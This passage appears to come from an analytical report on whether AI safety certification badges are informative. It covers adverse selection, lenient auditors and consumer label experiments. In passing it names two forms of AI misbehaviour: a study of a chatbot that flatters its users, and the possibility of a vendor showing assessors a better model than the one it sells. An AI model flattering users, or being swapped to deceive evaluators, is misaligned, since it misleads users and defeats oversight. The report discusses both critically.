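For rare catastrophes, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, the sceptics have the better case. If the harm is rare enough, no practical number of safe answers in testing can rule it out. Kaur suggests that in such cases regulators should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and require other kinds of evidence. Until assessors can show that this other evidence works, officials have no good basis for calling them competent to certify that the risk is low.

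## Whether certified products and companies are in fact more trustworthy

A badge is nearly useless to a buyer if bad AI agents carry it about as often as good ones, even if the certifier's staff are skilled. Researchers can test for this by comparing how certified and uncertified products behave. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI safety badges, so the best evidence comes from website privacy seals, an energy label, breast implant certification and pollution audits.

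### How much a badge should change a buyer's mind

Before the manager sees a shield, she has some idea of how likely a vendor's agent is to be safe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the change that the shield should make:

odds of safety after seeing the badge = odds before × P(badge given safe) / P(badge given unsafe)

The odds are the chance that the agent is safe divided by the chance that it is not. The fraction on the right is the share of safe agents that have the badge divided by the share of unsafe agents that have it. If the fraction is 1, the manager learns nothing from the badge. If it is below 1, she should trust the agent less than she did before.

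Suppose 1,000 AI customer-service agents are on sale and 800 are safe enough for a shop to use, so the odds that any one agent is safe enough are 4 to 1. Every vendor applies for two badges, one of which is selective.

| | Selective badge | Badge that nearly every applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agents with the badge | 480 of 800 (60%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Unsafe agents with the badge | 10 of 200 (5%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
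| P(badge given safe) / P(badge given unsafe) | 12 | 1.06 |
| Odds that an agent with the badge is safe | 48 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Chance that an agent with the badge is safe | 98% | 81% |
| Chance that an agent without it is safe | 63% | 67% |

If the manager buys an agent with the selective badge, her risk of getting an unsafe one falls from 20% to 2%. With the other badge, it falls only to 19%. The selective certifier also rejects 320 safe agents, so a missing badge is a reason for some doubt but not proof that an agent is dangerous.

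A badge can be uninformative even if the certifier refuses many applicants. A certifier that tossed a coin for each applicant would refuse about half of them, but untrustworthy applicants would be as likely to get the badge as trustworthy ones.

Many vendors never apply for certification, so the share of certified vendors that are safe depends on who applies as well as on who passes. If a third of all vendors are unsafe, unsafe vendors are twice as likely to apply as safe ones, and everyone who applies passes, then only half of certified vendors are safe. Unsafe vendors could easily be more likely to apply, because a company that customers already trust gains little from a badge, while a dubious one may gain a lot. Economists call this problem adverse selection. A similar problem affects health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

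### The seal that was a bad sign

In the early 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. The FTC had endorsed such private programmes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

The economist Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), checked whether sites with a seal behaved better than sites without one. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. The software also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman combined these results for about half a million of the most popular sites with the membership lists of two rival privacy seals, TRUSTe and the Better Business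 Bureau's BBBOnLine.

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

In Edelman's counts, sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The odds that a popular site was trustworthy were 39 to 1. A visitor who noticed the seal should have multiplied those odds by about 0.45, lowering them to about 17 to 1.

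For BBBOnLine, the fraction is about 2.4, which would make its seal a good sign. But only three untrustworthy sites had that seal, and four more such sites would have eliminated the difference, so the result is not statistically significant.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection combined with weak checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, and some of its rules repeated duties that sites already had, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. It charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. In ten years it reportedly revoked two certificates. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 different messages a week.

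BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to their local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These checks were slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, including those with less popular sites.) Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in 1998, so he assumed that sites that were untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so. The trend still fits his account, in which reputable founding members gave the seal a good name that later applicants exploited.

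Edelman repeated his comparison using only sites with downloads or email forms, to address the objection that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites with more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were still more likely to fail. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so Maxmoolah may have complied with them. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. His figures are therefore better evidence of how useful the seal was to visitors than of how well TRUSTe applied its own rules. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

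TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that about 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true even if the seal were uninformative. If TRUSTe passed 88% of both trustworthy and untrustworthy applicants, a fraction of 0.45 would mean that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to apply. The required changes may have improved the sites, but sites that started from a low level could still be worse than average afterwards.

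Edelman suggests that companies kept paying for worthless seals because some buyers were slow to learn that the seals meant nothing, and others never learned. A certifier can make money from both groups' trust for years.

In 2014 the FTC brought a case against TRUSTe. It alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews of certified companies that its website promised. It also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each alleged missed review. The FTC did not measure how the certified sites behaved, so its case does not confirm Edelman's figures, but a certifier that skips reviews will find it hard to notice when a member starts sending excessive email.

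### A petrol-powered alarm clock with a government label

Unlike TRUSTe, which was a private body, Energy Star is a US government label. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran it together, and shoppers could get tax credits or rebates for some products that carried it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star label over nine months by submitting 20 invented products from four fake manufacturers. *Covert Testing Shows the Energy Star Program Certification Process Is Vulnerable to Fraud and Abuse* (2010) reports that 15 of the products won the label. The programme rejected two, and GAO withdrew the other three.

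One of the products Energy Star approved was a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Another was a "room air cleaner" whose submitted picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies found two of the fake manufacturers on Energy Star's list of partners and contacted them to buy their products.

The government had written the standards, owned the mark and published the list, but for most products it accepted the manufacturer's own energy figures. Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. For two of those, the programme required verification by a particular outside firm, and GAO could not avoid this requirement. For another, GAO avoided the verification requirement by falsely declaring that the product met a safety standard.

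GAO's result limits how much the label could have helped buyers tell honest products from fraudulent ones. If 75% of fraudulent products get a badge, then even if every honest product gets one, honest products are only 1.33 times as likely to have it. Most real manufacturers were not frauds, though, and competitors could test each other's products and report false claims. The EPA's inspector general had tested 60 labelled products shortly before, and nearly all met the standard. But some unlabelled products did just as well, so shoppers may have learned little from the label even when manufacturers were honest.

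From 2011, a laboratory recognised by the EPA had to test each product, and a recognised certifier had to review the results, before the manufacturer could use the Energy Star label. A product that did not exist, such as the petrol-powered alarm clock, could therefore no longer qualify. Each year, certifiers also had to retest at least 10% of the models they had certified. The label looked the same after these changes, so shoppers could not tell from the logo that it had become much better evidence of energy efficiency.

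### Breast implants from an audited factory

Germany had designated TÜV Rheinland as a notified body for medical devices, which made it an outside assessor with official status. TÜV approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) and the design documents for its breast implants. PIP could then put CE marking on the implants and sell them across Europe.

The documents specified a medical silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other makes. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the industrial gel. It did not test finished implants or check the company's business records, which might have shown purchases of the gel. In March 2010, after surgeons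 had reported ruptures, French inspectors went to the factory and found containers of unapproved silicone.

The courts disagreed about how much TÜV should have done.

| Court | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille criminal court | 2013 | Sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud |
| EU Court of Justice | 2017 | A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply |
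| German Federal Court of Justice | 2017 | Rejected a patient's claim against TÜV |
| German Federal Court of Justice | 2020 | Ruled in another case that patients could in principle claim against a notified body that failed in its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court |
| Paris Court of Appeal | 2021 | Found TÜV negligent, after earlier French courts had ruled both ways |

The German authorities had found TÜV competent to assess medical devices, and TÜV had found that PIP's documents and procedures met the rules. Both findings could be correct even though PIP's breast implants were filled with the wrong gel. An auditor who sees only what a company chooses to show will pass a careful liar about as often as an honest manufacturer. An AI vendor could do much the same thing by giving its assessor a better model than the one it sells.

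The EU has since changed its medical device law to require notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples, which directly addresses PIP's method. A dishonest manufacturer could still cheat for years between unannounced visits.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

TRUSTe, TÜV and the private AI schemes all charge the companies they assess. Critics have long blamed this arrangement for lenient certification, but the link is hard to prove because strict and lenient certifiers differ in many other ways. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested the link.

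Gujarat required many factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. The state's pollution regulator approved the auditors, and each audit team needed suitable qualifications. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

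- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings soon afterwards, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose them so the factories would pass.

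A clean audit was therefore very weak evidence that a factory complied. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, 52 of every 59 violators passed, and the fraction in the formula was at most 1.13. A factory with a clean report had at most a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for all factories.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. If that reduction applied equally to the particulate readings, about ten violators would pass instead of 52, and a clean report would raise the chance of compliance from 41% to about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were more truthful under the new one. They knew how to measure pollution, so their false reports came from their incentives rather than a lack of skill.

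In response, the factories also cut their pollution, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator tended to reserve severe penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might produce auditors who are lazy rather than corrupt. The regulator could also compel factories to accept the auditor it sent, which a voluntary AI scheme could not do. An engineer can repeat a soot reading the next day and expect roughly the same number, whereas assessors of AI agents disagree about what to measure. Still, a private scheme could copy parts of the system by assigning auditors itself, paying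 them from pooled fees, and having another firm repeat some of the 2,000 test conversations.

### How people respond to AI labels

Vendors will pay for badges only if buyers respond to them. Most experiments on AI labels measure that response by describing an imaginary product to members of the public and asking how much they trust it. These experiments can't show whether certified AI is better, because the products don't exist.

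*Beyond Black Boxes* (Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects, from three experiments. Glaum's earlier master's thesis, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes two experiments on the same subject. These may well be the first two experiments in the 2026 article, so the thesis should not count as separate confirmation.

Participants in the first two experiments imagined applying for a job with a company that used "MyJob", an AI system that decided whom to invite for an interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw no label. In the second experiment, a third group saw a longer label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group. The third experiment used the longer label and added systems for university admissions and for recommending music and television series.

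| Experiment | Participants | Label | Change in trust in the system's ability (7-point scale) | Change in intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media | Short | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited through social media | Short | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same study | Long | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, broadly representative of the UK | Long | About +0.8 | About +0.6 |

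The third experiment is the most reliable guide because its sample was larger and more varied. The short label's effect doubled between the first and second experiments, although both used the same imaginary system and recruitment method. An effect of 2 points on a 7-point scale is very large, and it shrank considerably when the researchers moved beyond young, mostly German volunteers.

The wording probably explains part of the effect. In the third experiment, participants read that the label came from "a foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness" and that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria proposed by an EU expert group. People who have just read that experts found a system trustworthy will naturally rate it as more trustworthy. A buyer who notices a small shield on a web page gets no such explanation. Participants also could not check whether the foundation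 was any good, so a vendor that invented both the foundation and the label might well get the same result, though it would risk breaking laws against deception.

People trusted the system's ability about half a point more with the longer label than with the short one. The longer label listed principles such as transparency and accountability but gave no test results. A seller could therefore make a badge more persuasive by adding words, without doing more testing.

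Almeida and colleagues also found that a label on one system reduced trust in another system without one. In the third experiment, participants rated two systems, the second of which was always described as not having received a label. Participants who had seen a label on the first system rated the second system's ability at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no labels. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Trust in the system's goodwill and integrity was not significantly lower.

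Some loss of trust in an unlabelled product is reasonable if the label is selective. Among the 1,000 agents in the example, the chance that an agent is safe drops from 80% to 63% when it lacks the selective badge. But the participants did not know how selective the label was or whether the second company had applied for it. A small vendor with a good agent and no money for certification could lose sales to a certified rival with a worse one.

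In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Others had no label and, like most real products without a certificate, no notice saying so. People trusted products with higher ratings more and were more inclined to use them. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium one. If real buyers do the same, a company with a low rating will hide it whenever the law allows, because buyers will then assume that its product is average.

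Pfeuffer deliberately did not tell participants how a product earned each colour. They knew only that the label reflected seven EU criteria, but it still changed their ratings.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they also understood these seals least. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, with larger effects when the stakes were high. Almeida and colleagues used some of the same scenarios and found no difference between high and low stakes.

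People's statements about trust may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. In the study *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 participants worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the study, certification raised trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53. After people had used the system, their trust depended mainly on how well it worked, and a badly performing system disappointed them more if it was certified. This is reassuring for products whose faults are easy to see, but less so for the retailer's agent, because the manager may never notice that it leaks addresses.

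*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that flatters its users, with 2,610 participants. The two warnings that mentioned flattery or its effects slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed people. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that a certificate could affect how people invest without changing their stated trust. A researcher who relied on a survey about trust would overestimate the warnings' effect on behaviour and could miss the certificate's.

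### Whether buyers can tell official labels from private ones

Almeida and colleagues attributed their label to a private foundation, with criteria from an official EU group, so participants did not have to choose between a state label and a private one. The most relevant evidence on that choice comes from Blösser and Weihrauch's *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024). They asked 404 people in the UK how far they would approve of one kind of certifier, which varied between participants, certifying AI for uses such as medical imaging, predictive policing and mortgage pricing.

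| Certifier | Average approval (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government's lead was statistically significant over the last two, but not over non-governmental organisations. The lead came from health and safety uses. For finance and social services, such as pensions and housing, approval did not differ significantly between certifiers.

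The bottom two rows are more worrying because participants approved of a company certifying itself about as much as they approved of an outside firm doing it, although the outside firm's independence is the main reason to have certification. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, perhaps because they assumed that a company would have an ethics board or other internal controls. All participants had also read that the certifier would test the AI against international standards, which made self-certification sound more rigorous than it often is.

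People express sensible preferences about certifiers when researchers ask them. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, published by the UK government, reports that participants wanted independent, expert certifiers. For most of them, though, knowing a product was certified was enough to build trust without further information. In another study, which OwnYourAI summarises, researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and laypeople. Both groups thought highly of independent organisations and government agencies as certifiers, and the experts rated private companies low. The laypeople saw certification as a clear sign of trustworthiness, while the experts wanted to know how robust the process was. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted something centralised, so that not everyone could "make up their own label".

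People also seem to care what a certificate covers. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that for high-risk uses, people trusted certification of the AI application itself more than certification of the development process or management system. This suggests they would prefer a test of the refund agent to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the management system. For low-risk uses, certifying the management system seemed to work best.

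Preferences like these help a buyer only if she can tell who issued a badge and what it covers. Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem* suggests that many people cannot. Amtivo showed Britons ten real trust marks and three it had invented, including logos for a "Residential Electrical Safety Authority" and a "UK Plumbing Assessment Scheme", and says that one in three people fell for the fakes. Amtivo sells certification and gains from worry about false marks, and none of the marks concerned AI, but the invented names show how easily a private badge can sound official.

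No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the question directly for AI. A researcher could show four groups the same agent with the same shield, and tell the first that a government agency had issued it, the second that a private firm had, and the third that the vendor had. The fourth would see the shield with no explanation, as most buyers do. The participants should include purchasing managers, since nearly all the evidence so far comes from the general public, who would not be choosing an agent for a furniture shop.
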